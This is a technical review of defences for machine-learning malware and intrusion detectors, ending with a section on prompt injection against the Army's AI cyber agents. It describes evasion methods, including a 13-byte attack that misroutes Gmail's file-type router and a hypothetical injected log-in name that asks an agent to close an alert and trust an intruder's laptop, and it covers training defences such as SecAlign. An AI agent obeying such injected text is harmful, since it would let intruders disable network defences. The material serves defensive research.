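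The researchers give an algorithm for Markov logic networks, which attach a weight to each logical rule, and for one family of Bayesian networks, another type of probabilistic model. They report much stronger guarantees than for a single neural network. *CARE* (2022) has the same goal and uses variational inference, an approximate method that reduces the computation needed to reason over many rules.

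There seems to be no published certificate of this kind for a malware or intrusion detector. Such certificates usually cover only changes up to a certain size, a limit that fits malware badly. A guarantee for the changes an attacker can really make could still be useful, but it is much harder to prove than one for small changes to an image's pixels.

### KnowGraph on a nuclear laboratory's network

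*KnowGraph* (Zhou, Lal and colleagues, 2024) applies a reasoning layer to real network records to find an intruder moving from one computer to another. The records come from the internal network of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which makes them closer to a military network than most datasets in this field. They cover 58 days and contain 1.6 billion log-in events across 17,684 computers. Removing repeats left 45 million connections between machines, of which only 518 were malicious.

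KnowGraph represents the computers as points and the log-ins as lines between them, and uses graph neural networks, which judge each line partly by what surrounds it. One model scores each log-in. Another scores it from its immediate neighbourhood, and a third predicts whether it used NTLM, an older and less secure Windows log-in protocol. Three rules connect the models:

- If the main model calls a log-in malicious, it should have used NTLM.
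- If the neighbourhood model calls it malicious, the main model should too.
- If the neighbourhood model calls it harmless, the main model should too.

The reasoning layer is a Markov logic network. Each rule has a weight w, and a set of answers that obeys the rule is e^w times as likely as one that breaks it, other things being equal. Calculating the result exactly is too slow on a large graph, so the researchers train another graph neural network to approximate it, which makes the reasoning layer partly a learned model, like the models it checks.

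All the systems did well when the test records resembled the training records. The table shows results from a harder test, on later traffic that differed from the training data. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious log-in gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Euler is an earlier detector with the same design as KnowGraph's main model.

| System | AUC | Malicious log-ins caught at 0.5% false positives | Caught at 2% |
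|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 0.897 | 0% | 25% |
| Neighbourhood model alone | 0.827 | 16% | 40% |
| KnowGraph | 0.911 | 36% | 59% |

At the strictest setting, KnowGraph caught more than twice as many malicious log-ins as the better of its rivals. Applied to the whole dataset, however, that setting would find about 184 of the 518 and raise about 225,000 false alarms, which would still overwhelm the analysts.

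Expert knowledge may also explain little of the gain. Two of the three rules only require two learned models to agree, and any method of combining models does something similar. Adding only the NTLM rule raised the AUC from 0.897 to 0.900. The full system did better than either addition alone, so the rule may have helped more when combined with the other addition.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the system on fraud at eBay, with eight models and several rules, but these results are harder to interpret. The rules written by eBay's experts got weights of about 0.0017 and 0.0016, so obeying one made a set of answers only about 0.2% more likely. Several other rules got slightly negative weights, which mildly favour breaking them. Weights this small seem unlikely to have corrected many verdicts.

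The experts' knowledge did help on transactions from twenty later days. On these, the main learned model's average precision, a measure that is high only when the highest-scoring cases are mostly real fraud, fell from 0.587 to 0.0001. Two simple checks, based on account age and on mismatched postcodes and prices, scored only 0.053 and 0.069, but that was slightly better than on the earlier days. The combined system, KnowGraph, reached 0.121. Hakim and colleagues describe this as an improvement of more than 1,200 times, which is correct but mostly reflects how badly the learned model had failed. At a 0.5% false positive rate, KnowGraph caught less than 1% of the fraud, or about 3% with an added technique that averages over randomly disturbed copies of the models.

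Both experiments test KnowGraph on change over time, and they suggest that rules can remain useful when the data shift. Neither experiment includes an attacker trying to fool KnowGraph, so they don't show what such an attacker could do.

### ODXU, the West Point system

Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, describe ODXU, which researchers at the University of West Florida and the US Military Academy at West Point developed with funding from the academy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It judges individual packets by their contents:

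1. A tool converts each packet's contents into 1,500 numbers, one per byte, and discards the header, which holds the addresses.
2. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress those numbers and reconstruct them.
3. A clustering step adjusts the compressed version so that similar packets group together and different groups move apart. It leaves 12 numbers per packet.
4. XGBoost, a program that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, uses the 12 numbers to label the packet as harmless or as a particular kind of attack.

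The main test compared ODXU with two ordinary neural networks on CIC-IDS-2017, a civilian research dataset with 7.6 million labelled packets in 15 classes. The researchers first removed some packets from the largest classes.

| Measure | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | ODXU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets given the right class | 93.4% | 93.9% | 96.9% |
| "Harmless" verdicts that were wrong | 25.3% | 19.2% | 9.2% |
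| Harmless packets flagged as attacks | 2.6% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| Attack packets missed (calculated) | about 6% | about 4% | about 2% |

The paper defines the false omission rate, in the second row, as the share of attacks that the system passes as harmless. The table uses the usual definition, the share of packets passed as harmless that are actually attacks, because only that definition is consistent with the paper's other figures. The last row follows from those figures if about 15% of the test packets were harmless.

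ODXU clearly beat the convolutional network. Compared with the fully connected network, it missed about a third as many attack packets but raised nearly four times as many false alarms. Its false positive rate of almost 10% would make it unusable on a busy network. The paper doesn't compare the systems at the same false positive rate, so it isn't clear which would do better in practice. ODXU's largest gains were on a few difficult attacks. For example, it correctly labelled 77% of packets from Heartbleed, an attack that leaks a server's memory, compared with 14% for the fully connected network.

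The researchers then adapted the trained system to ACI-IoT-2023, an Army Cyber Institute dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. The best approach kept the autoencoder unchanged, retrained the clustering and fine-tuned the trees. With about 16,000 training packets, it reached 98.4% accuracy, compared with 98.1% for the fully connected network and 96.8% for the convolutional one. The gain over the fully connected network is small, but a military unit with little labelled data would benefit if it could reuse most of a system trained elsewhere.

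ODXU also estimates how likely each of its answers is to be wrong. The simplest estimates use the spread of probabilities across the classes. The researchers compared these estimates with metamodels, second models trained to predict the classifier's mistakes. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of correct answers as mistakes, the best metamodel identified 54% of the actual mistakes on CIC-IDS-2017, compared with 40% for the simple estimates.

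A harder test left one kind of attack out of the training data and checked whether the system was uncertain about it. Tran and colleagues conclude that metamodels were consistently better than simple estimates, which was true on an overall measure but not at the 5% setting on CIC-IDS-2017. There, the metamodels flagged only about 14% of the unfamiliar packets as unfamiliar, while the simple estimates flagged 21%. On the Army data, the best metamodel flagged 59% and the best simple estimate 46%.

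### What "robust" means in that title

Tran and colleagues did not test ODXU against adversarial attacks. "Robust" in their title refers to accuracy, handling unfamiliar kinds of attack and working on a second dataset. None of these involves an opponent who alters packets to fool ODXU. The uncertainty estimates might not catch such an opponent, because an attacker can aim for a confident wrong answer as easily as an uncertain one.

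Decision trees may also not provide protection by themselves. The random forest that Raj and colleagues tested failed after tiny shifts in its inputs. That was a different kind of tree model on different data, so ODXU may be less fragile, but this would need to be tested.

Whether ODXU is neurosymbolic depends on what counts as symbolic reasoning. Tran and colleagues argue that it is, because each path through a decision tree is an if-then rule that can be written as a logical formula. The paths do have this form, which makes the trees easier to inspect than a neural network. The argument against is that no expert wrote these rules. XGBoost learned them from the same kind of data as the neural network, and they refer to 12 compressed numbers that have no plain meaning. An analyst learns very little from "if the seventh number exceeds 0.3", and such a rule can't express a policy like the one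 about printers.

Hakim and colleagues note that the strictest definitions in the field require a single training process that adjusts the neural and symbolic parts together, while the broadest include almost any combination of the two. ODXU trains its neural part first and its trees afterwards, so it would not meet the strictest definitions. For security, it matters more whether the two parts would fail on different inputs. ODXU's trees receive everything through the neural network, so if an attacker can make the 12 numbers of a hostile packet match those of a harmless one, the trees cannot tell the packets apart.

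### How few systems face an attacker

Hakim and colleagues survey 103 publications. They class 22 as deeply integrated, meaning the neural and symbolic parts train together or in closely linked steps. Another 55 have identifiable parts that interact, such as a language model that calls a theorem prover. The remaining 26 are not neurosymbolic, and the survey includes them for comparison.

The survey doesn't count how many publications tested their systems against someone trying to fool them. Only four publications in its appendix are labelled "adversarial". All four are in the group of 55, and two of the four are about generating attacks. Papers under other labels may also contain attack experiments, so four isn't a reliable total, but it suggests that such tests are rare. The survey states that neurosymbolic systems are more resilient to evasion and cites three papers on adversarial examples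 as support, but none of the three mentions rules or logic in its title.

The survey's count of 22 deeply integrated systems is also uncertain, because at least one seems to be in the wrong group. The survey lists ODXU as a logic tensor network with logical axioms, but the paper by Tran and colleagues describes clustering followed by XGBoost.

### When the attacker knows the rules

Written rules are easy to understand, which helps the attacker as well as the analyst. Evading a neural network usually takes many trials or a copy of the model, but an intruder who obtains a list of rules can simply read what to avoid. A military's detection rules may leak when a laptop is captured, and an intruder could guess many of them from published guidance.

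KnowGraph's NTLM rule shows how a rule can help an intruder who knows it. The rule "malicious log-ins use NTLM" also implies that a log-in without NTLM is probably harmless. An intruder whose stolen credentials work with Kerberos, a more secure protocol, could use that instead and make the log-in look safer to the reasoning layer. The rule describes a habit of past intruders that others can easily avoid.

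Rules work better when they describe something the attacker needs to do. A spy has to get documents out of the network, so a rule about large transfers from a file server to an unfamiliar address is harder to avoid. The intruder can still send the documents slowly or through a trusted service, but this takes more time and effort. A developer can test for this kind of evasion by giving the attacker the full list of rules and measuring how often the whole system fails, because testing the neural network alone would miss it.

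### Findings that fail together

Adding log-odds is only correct if the findings are independent. Suppose the two rules on the disguised file both look for suspicious text, one for the names of certain system functions and the other for web addresses. If they always fire together, the second adds no information. The correct log-odds are then −3 + 2.2 = −0.8, a probability of 31%, but the layer would still count both rules and report 80%. On a harmless file that triggered both, the same error would produce a false alarm.

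The error is more dangerous when it favours the attacker. Compressing the program with a packing tool would hide both the function names and the addresses, so neither rule would fire. The layer would then put the probability of malware at 0.06%, far below the 5% that the fooled detector gave by itself. If the system sends doubtful files to an analyst, the rules could make it less likely that anyone looks at this one.

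The proof by Gürel and colleagues depends on a similar assumption. They allow attacks to make every model less accurate, but assume that, among attacked inputs of a given class, one model's error doesn't make another's more likely. An attacker who designs a change to fool two models at once breaks that assumption. The assumption is also doubtful for KnowGraph, because all the models it uses on the laboratory's data rely on the same graph of log-ins.

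Developers can check for this by measuring how accurate each rule is on attacks that have already fooled the detector. If a rule is right 90% of the time overall but only half the time on those attacks, its weight should be about zero in the cases where the defender needs it. Rules that use different evidence from the detector are more likely to stay accurate. For example, a file scanner could gain more from a record of which machines the program contacts than from another test of the program's text.

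### Rules that age

A rule can also become wrong without any attack. If an organisation stops using NTLM, the NTLM rule will never again match an intruder, and the lack of a match will make every intruder look less suspicious. The thresholds in eBay's rules, such as how new an account must be to look suspicious, depend on current customers and would need adjusting as the customers change.

In their survey, Hakim and colleagues say neurosymbolic systems aren't always the best choice, partly because experts have to write and check each rule, and new attacks can appear faster than they can do so. They also warn that logical checks may be too slow for networks that carry millions of packets a second, and that systems made of several models may need more computing power than small devices have. A vehicle's onboard computer may therefore have to run a simpler version, and new rules may reach it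 late over a poor radio link.

In the eBay results, the experts' checks held up over twenty days while the learned models became nearly useless, so the problem should not be overstated. Outdated rules are also much easier to find than outdated patterns inside a neural network, because a person can read a rule and notice that it refers to a protocol nobody uses any more.

### Satisfying the logic for the wrong reasons

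A network can satisfy a rule without learning the relationship it describes. In the cross-site scripting example, the penalty was a(1 − b), where a is the network's confidence that the request is an attack and b is its confidence that the request contains script code. Training can reduce this penalty by raising b, but also by lowering a, so a network that never reports cross-site scripting has a penalty of zero. The ordinary training loss discourages this, but only weakly if the attack is rare in the data.

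The network can also learn the wrong meaning for b. If every request with script code in the training data is long, it may learn to recognise long requests instead. Its answers would then satisfy the rule and look correct in testing, but a short malicious request would get past both the network and the rule meant to back it up. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It is a particular risk when the developer has labels for the final verdict but not for the intermediate steps.

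The remedy is to test the intermediate answers separately. Zhou and colleagues did this for four models that detect particular kinds of fraud at eBay. Their average precision ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, so the reasoning layer received some poor answers even before the data changed. For the scripting detector, a developer could hand-label a few hundred requests, including short ones and harmless ones, by whether they contain code, then compare those labels with b. If b correlates more strongly with length than with the presence of code, the network has satisfied the logic without learning the concept, and adding more rules about that concept won't fix the problem.

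## Protecting the model with filters, voting and secret components

Unlike rules, the protections in this section don't need experts to write them or labelled examples to check them, and they leave the detector's task unchanged. Developers can clean a file before the detector scores it, combine the results of several models, keep part of the system secret, or have the detector classify pieces of the file separately and combine the results by vote. All the experiments below used civilian files and systems.

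### Cleaning and masking the input

The simplest filter removes material that an attacker can change freely. A program file contains instructions that the computer executes and bytes that it never does, such as those added at the end by the appending attack. A filter can set all the non-executable bytes to zero before the detector scores the file. Lucas and colleagues report that earlier researchers found this made attacks on those bytes much less successful and kept clean accuracy high. An attacker can respond by disguising non-executable bytes as executable, so that the filter leaves them in place.

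Attacks on the instructions themselves need a different filter. The replacement attack swaps instructions for others that do the same thing. A filter can cancel the effect by always substituting whichever version comes first in a fixed order. This worked in earlier tests, but the defender has to know every swap the attacker might use. The filter also has to disassemble each file before the detector can score it, which is probably too slow for a busy gateway.

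The displacement attack is harder to reverse. It fills the gaps it creates with instructions that do nothing, which a filter could in principle delete. But an attacker can instead fill the gaps with an opaque predicate, a test whose outcome the attacker knows but a filter can't easily compute. The filter then can't determine which of the following instructions will run, so it can't safely delete any of them.

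A filter that can't find the altered bytes can mask bytes at random, which may cover some of them. Lucas and colleagues reimplemented this defence in 2023 and masked 25% of each program's executable bytes. The displacement attack's success rate fell from 86% to 65%, but the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 96% to 56%, so the detector missed 44% of undisguised malicious programs. Adversarial training did far better on both measures.

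If a detector receives a list of numbers, a gentler filter can round them so that small changes disappear. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 255 and the filter rounds it to the nearest multiple of 16. Both 100 and 103 become 96, so an attacker gains nothing by changing 100 to 103. However, the filter enlarges a small change that crosses a rounding boundary. Moving the feature from 103 to 105 changes the rounded value from 96 to 112.

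In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) round input values more coarsely when the detector is less certain. They measure uncertainty by running the detector ten times with random parts of it switched off and comparing the scores. For uncertain files, they also consult a second model that uses simpler features. Average attack success fell from 72% to 34%, while accuracy on unmodified files fell from 91.4% to 91.0%. Adversarial training reduced attack success further in the same tests, to 29%.

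Chaudhary and Doppalpudi argue that their system is still the better choice because adversarial training makes a detector need ten times as much computation to run. That figure is hard to believe, because adversarial training changes a network's parameters without making the network bigger, so the finished detector should run as fast as before.

The 34% may also be too low. Most of the attacks changed lists of features within a size limit. The one adapted to the defence succeeded 31.5% of the time, less often than the standard C&W attack, which succeeded 37% of the time. Knowing about a defence shouldn't make an attacker less successful, so a better-adapted attack would probably succeed more often.

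### Several models, or several copies, voting

Defenders can also have several models vote on the same file. If each of three detectors misses a disguised program 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority will miss it only about 10% of the time.

An alteration that fools one model often fools others too. Nasr and colleagues trained models to identify file types, varying only their random starting values and the order of the training data. When an attacker altered 10 bytes of a file to fool one model, the altered file also fooled another 35% of the time. These models get only about 1% of ordinary files wrong. An attacker who has all the voting models can succeed more often by searching for an alteration that fools them all at once.

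Voting may therefore add little by itself. The six unhardened models in the AMDS experiment still got nearly half of the noisy records wrong.

A single model can also vote many times on the same file. The defender makes 20 copies of the file, changes each one at random, and takes the model's majority verdict. One version of this defence blanks out a fifth of the bytes in each copy, and another deletes about 3% of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) tested both on three neural networks. The table shows how many of 500 malicious programs each system caught under an attack that combined several ways of inserting misleading bytes.

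| Network | No defence | Random blanking | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 33% | 25% | 66% |
| MalConvGCT | 81% | 75% | 67% |
| AvastConv | 31% | 33% | 29% |

Random deletion doubled detection on MalConv but reduced it on the other two networks. It worked best against an attack that inserts sections copied from harmless software, raising MalConv's detection from 26% to 92%. Random changes do little against a concentrated attack. If an attacker inserts one long block of misleading bytes, blanking a random fifth of the file leaves about four-fifths of that block in every copy, so all the copies tend to mislead the model in the same way.

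### How 13 bytes misdirected Gmail's scanners

Many of these attacks are easier when the attacker has a copy of the model, and Google had publicly released the model used in one part of Gmail. Running the most advanced malware scanners on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail uses specialised ones. It first runs a quick signature check, and file-type detectors then route the attachment to the right scanner, such as the one for PDFs or the one for Windows programs.

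One of these routers, Magika, is a neural network that examines only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published it as open-source software with the same parameters that Gmail used. Nasr and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, could therefore make a white-box attack on it, with permission from the Gmail team.

The attack changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as comments in a PDF or the names of files in a ZIP archive. In tests on seven common formats, changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files, and the attack always succeeded with no limit on the number of bytes changed. If the router then sends a PDF somewhere other than the PDF scanner, the attacker doesn't have to fool that scanner.

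The 90% figure applies to the router, not to Gmail as a whole. To test the full system, the researchers picked a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products already missed. They removed its .pdf extension because Gmail seemed to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account they controlled, and the file opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. This is a proof of concept with one file, and some recipients would hesitate to open an attachment with no extension.

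Google credits the Magika router with allowing its specialised document scanners to check 11% more files, which is a good reason to keep it. The researchers looked for a private version that would resist attacks built on the published one. They assumed that the attacker would know the method and could train substitute models, but would not have the private parameters.

The researchers tried adversarial training on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% without adversarial training to 97% with the 10-byte version and below 90% with the 15-byte version. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time. The researchers dropped the method because even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of Gmail users.

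Other options preserved accuracy but could not stop an attacker with enough computing power. Retraining the router from a new random start reduced the success rate of a 10-byte attack to 35%, but the attacker could raise it again by training more substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Taking the 1,536 bytes from slightly different positions was harder to defeat, but the success rate passed 90% as the attacker trained up to 4,096 substitutes. The attacker could also save much of that work by sending test files and using the router's classifications to narrow down the positions. Changing the network's layout gave similarly temporary protection, as did training the published version so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private version's.

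### Hiding a key

The defence that Google deployed scrambles the file with a secret key before the model receives it. It works in three steps:

1. The software takes the usual 1,536 bytes and divides them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
2. It scrambles each block with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using the secret key.
3. The model classifies the scrambled blocks. Google trained it on files scrambled with the same key.

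The model can still identify file types because identical blocks always produce identical scrambled blocks. If many PDFs start with the same 16 bytes, their scrambled versions will also share their first 16 bytes, and the model can learn to associate those bytes with PDFs. Full AES applies at least ten rounds, which would hide any resemblance between blocks that differ by even one byte. The router's accuracy dropped significantly as the researchers added rounds, so they used only one.

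An attacker without the key can't work out how changing a byte will change the numbers the model receives. Substitute models trained with other keys give misleading gradients. The attacker also can't cover all the possible keys by training more substitutes, because there are far too many, whereas the earlier defence could take its bytes from only a limited number of positions.

The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. The researchers tested the defence against an attacker who had trained 512 substitutes, each with a different key. Changing 50 bytes fooled the private router only 20% of the time. However, an attacker can change more than 50 bytes, because most common formats have room for more than 1,000 free bytes near the start of the file. With enough changes, even random ones can fool the router.

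This design follows Kerckhoffs' principle, since Google has published the method and keeps only the key and the trained parameters secret. If both leak, the attacker can include the scrambling in the gradient calculation and attack the router directly. Nasr and colleagues accept that their defence could not stop this attack.

If only the key leaks, the attacker can train substitutes that scramble files the same way the target does. The experiments didn't cover this case, but the remaining protection would probably be about as strong as that from retraining the router from a new random start, which additional substitutes overcame. Google also couldn't replace a leaked key as quickly as a password, because the model works only with the key used in its training and a new key would require training a new model.

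### When the enemy captures the device

Google can keep its key in guarded data centres, but a laptop at a forward post must hold both the key and the model because it has to scan files even when its radio link is down. Whoever captures the laptop may be able to extract both. Storing the key in a tamper-resistant chip would make this harder, but the captor could still run altered files through the working scanner as often as they liked. Nasr and colleagues warn that such a search, if large enough, can beat their defence.

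Secret keys are therefore more useful for limiting how much the enemy learns from one capture. In the earlier example, the mail gateway and the laptops share one model, but the headquarters could give each device its own key and a model trained with it. An enemy who captured ten laptops would then have ten models with the wrong keys for the gateway. That seems a weaker position than having 512 substitutes with the wrong keys, which fooled Google's router only 20% of the time at 50 bytes.

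Training and distributing a separate model for every laptop would be expensive. The headquarters could instead give each unit one shared key and accept that the capture of one laptop would expose all the others in the unit. It would need to learn of the capture quickly, because the other laptops would be vulnerable until they received a new key and model.

Scrambling may not work for a malware scanner. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it barely reduces their router's accuracy because file types look so different from one another, and they warn that accuracy could fall much more on harder tasks. Telling harmful programs from harmless ones is harder, because both can be Windows programs with the same overall structure. Before adopting the method, the headquarters should compare detection rates with and without scrambling, at a fixed false positive rate.

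### Certificates from voting over pieces of a file

A certificate covers every attack within its limit, including attacks by someone who has the model, so it would still hold if an adversary captured a laptop containing the model. Gibert and colleagues obtain a certificate by dividing a program into pieces of equal size and training a neural network to classify a single piece. In use, the network classifies every piece separately, and the majority verdict becomes the verdict for the whole program.

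Suppose a program divides into 20 pieces, and the network classifies 14 as malicious and 6 as harmless. An attacker who can alter three pieces can at worst turn three "malicious" votes into "harmless" ones. That leaves 11 to 9, so the scanner still flags the program. Altering four pieces could produce a tie at 10 to 10. Gibert and colleagues treat a tie as malicious, so their verdict would survive four altered pieces but not five. In general, with m votes for "malicious" and b for "harmless", their verdict is safe against Δ altered pieces if

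m − b ≥ 2Δ

If each piece is 512 bytes long, overwriting 1,024 consecutive bytes can affect up to three pieces, because the overwritten section may begin partway through one. Inserted content does less damage per byte because it adds new votes without changing the old ones. In the example, an attacker would have to add nine pieces, all classified as "harmless", to win the vote by 15 to 14. Gibert and colleagues first pad each section of the program to a whole number of pieces, so that inserted content doesn't shift the original bytes into different pieces.

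The table shows certified accuracy for MalConv with 512-byte pieces. Certified accuracy is the share of test programs that the detector is guaranteed to classify correctly, whatever the attacker writes within the stated limit.

| Size of the change, relative to the original file | Overwriting one continuous patch | Inserting new content |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 96% |
| 10% | 93% | 95% |
| 20% | 88% | 94% |
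| 30% | 80% | 92% |
| 40% | 62% | 88% |
| 50% | 0% | 86% |
| 90% | 0% | 43% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

These guarantees cover much larger changes than an earlier certificate for malware detectors. *RS-Del* (2023), the source of the random-deletion method, reached a certified accuracy of 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes, according to Gibert and colleagues. But the *RS-Del* guarantee holds wherever in the file those bytes are.

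Voting over pieces also worked well against real attacks. Under the combined attack in the earlier table, it caught 85% of malicious programs on MalConv, 83% on MalConvGCT and 79% on AvastConv. Clean accuracy fell from 97% to 96% on MalConv and by almost three percentage points on AvastConv. The researchers don't report detection at a fixed low false positive rate, where the losses could be greater. An analyst can also look at the individual votes to see which parts of a program seem malicious.

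The known weakness is padding, because harmless-looking content that at least doubles a program's size can outvote the original pieces. Detection fell significantly when Gibert and colleagues tried this. The threat model for the military mail gateway allows any file up to 25 megabytes, so a one-megabyte program could carry 24 megabytes of padding. The scanner could flag a file when only a quarter of its pieces look malicious, but this would cause more false alarms, and a fully malicious program would still get through with slightly more than three times its own size in padding.

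Even small changes can exceed the guarantee if they are scattered across the file. In the 20-piece example, the guarantee no longer applies once an attacker changes one byte in each of five malicious pieces, although those bytes might not change any votes. The replacement attack scatters its changes in this way, and repacking rewrites most of the file.

A more recent certificate applies voting to a list of features instead of raw bytes. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) make 50 copies of a program's 2,381 features, blank out some groups of features in each copy and add random noise to some of the rest. They calculate a guaranteed radius from how strongly the verdicts on the copies agree. In their worked example, 90 votes out of 100 give a radius of about 0.23, so no change to the features smaller than 0.23 in total would alter the verdict.

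There are two reasons to doubt how much this guarantees. The formula comes from a theorem about adding noise to every input number, whereas Giri and colleagues add noise to only a tenth of the features they keep. The radius is also tiny. Unless the developers rescale the features, adding one byte to the program would change its recorded size by 1, more than four times the radius.

The experiments don't settle the question either. The researchers rewrote malicious programs with an automatic tool, but the undefended detector still caught 99.80% of them, which left the defence almost nothing to improve. The voting detector caught 99.86%. It had a clear advantage only when the researchers added random noise to the features, whereas a real attacker would choose the changes that do the most damage. With 40% of the feature groups disturbed, the voting detector caught 99.6% of the rewritten programs,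 compared with 84% for the undefended detector.

### A score that an attacker can only raise

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, also consider it unrealistic to limit the size of an attacker's changes to malware, so they limit the kinds of change instead. Their detector uses only features that an attacker can raise but not lower, and its score never falls when a feature rises. If a malicious program scores above the alarm threshold, adding material cannot bring it below.

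They chose 40 suitable features, such as the number of sections in a program and the number of functions it imports. The frequency of each byte value would not qualify, because an attacker can lower one value's share of the file by adding text made of other bytes. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's second model uses byte frequencies as a feature that is supposedly harder to manipulate.

Attackers can also swap one system function for an equivalent, which lowers one count and raises another. Adding the two counts gives a feature that the swap doesn't change. Gimenez and colleagues designed a second detector, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. They don't claim a certificate for it, because it can learn only from the attacks in its training data.

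A detector of this kind has to ignore any sign that a program is harmless, because an attacker could add that sign to malware. This makes false alarms harder to avoid, and Gimenez and colleagues note that an earlier detector built on the same principle lost significant detection performance. The detector also cannot stop someone from deliberately causing false alarms, because anyone can raise a harmless program's score.

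For a military network, the more serious problem is that the guarantee rests on the assumption that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. That assumption is reasonable for criminals who rent their malware, but a state agency that writes its own can remove imported functions and rebuild the program. This lowers feature values that the detector's designers assumed could only rise.

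## Defending language-model analysts and automated responders

On 12 October 2026, the head of US Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said his command had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of AI agents, with roles such as network analysis. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the work began in April under a unit called Task Force Lexington, and that people still check everything the agents do. These agents investigate alerts and may eventually act without waiting for a person, whereas the detectors in the previous sections only return a score or a label. An attacker could therefore do more damage by misleading an agent than by fooling a file scanner.

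According to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*, 17 "agentic" elements already scan the Department of Defense's network every day, but no agent may accept a risk on its own authority. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes two related Army tools, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, which let soldiers query the Army's store of network data in plain language. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to Eubank, no agent has strayed yet and the command wants to loosen its limits on them gradually.

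With Project Griffin, the Army is trying to automate the response as well. It wants a system that takes in alerts, separates real threats from false alarms, and then isolates machines or blocks traffic through existing security tools, according to the solicitation excerpted in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. The Army received more than 100 submissions. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports that it chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, which seems too small a sum for a system covering the whole network.

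The Army's principal cyber advisor, Brandon Pugh, says its monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, but he gave no false positive rate. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* quotes Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber tools, as warning that vulnerable AI agents would give adversaries more to attack.

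### How an attacker reaches the agent

An agent that investigates an intrusion has to read records that may include text the intruder wrote. Suppose an intruder controls one laptop on a military network and uses it to guess passwords on a file server. Instead of a user name, the intruder types a claim that the laptop belongs to an approved security test, with a request to close the alert and add the laptop to a list of trusted machines. The log-in fails, and the server records the attempt in its log, including the text typed as the user name.

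An agent that reviews the server's alerts will read that entry. If it follows the sentence as an instruction, the intruder has succeeded through prompt injection, the technique that FRUITSHELL's developers tried, without needing access to the model. Mail subjects, file names and comments inside scripts can carry such instructions too.

For a language-model agent, injected text is equivalent to the misleading bytes an attacker adds to malware. The perturbation set contains every text that fits in a field the attacker can write to, which is far too many to list.

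### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

One defence is to train the model to treat instructions inside data as material to analyse. StruQ, an early version of this defence, separates the trusted request from the untrusted data with reserved markers and strips those markers from the data so an attacker can't forge them. It then trains the model on inputs containing injected instructions, each paired with the correct response. This is the adversarial training described in earlier sections, except that the training target is a written response instead of the label "harmful".

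SecAlign, its successor, also shows the model what not to do. Each training example has an input x that contains an injection, a good response y_w that carries out the trusted request, and a bad response y_l that obeys the injection. For the poisoned log entry, y_w would isolate the laptop and y_l would close the alert. Training minimises

−ln σ( β · ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

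Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability the original model assigned to it. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the good response twice as likely and the bad one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.05.

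According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign cut the success of both hand-written and optimised attacks to nearly zero in its first tests. However, in *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that SecAlign could make a larger model useless as an agent. Every injection in SecAlign's training examples came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model then did nothing.

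Chen and colleagues made two changes. They put about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. They also used the original model's own answers as the good and bad responses, so that training would change its behaviour only where security required it. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model, and for two commercial models whose developers had added their own defences. AgentDojo is a set of office tasks, such as reading files and sending messages, with injections planted in the material. SEP tests whether a model follows instructions hidden in text it should only process.

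| Model | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attack success | SEP attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama with SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Llama with Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 2.3% | 74.6% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success on AgentDojo is not evidence of security, because the agent did almost nothing at all. Meta-SecAlign's gain in completed tasks is unusual. The undefended Llama model often failed to call a tool or got stuck in loops, and the training happened to fix this. On another model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed tasks fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

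The commercial models rarely followed injections on AgentDojo but often did on SEP. Their developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are out of date. The gap between the two columns still shows that a model can resist injections in one kind of task and follow them in another. None of these tests used security logs.

### What happened when attackers adapted

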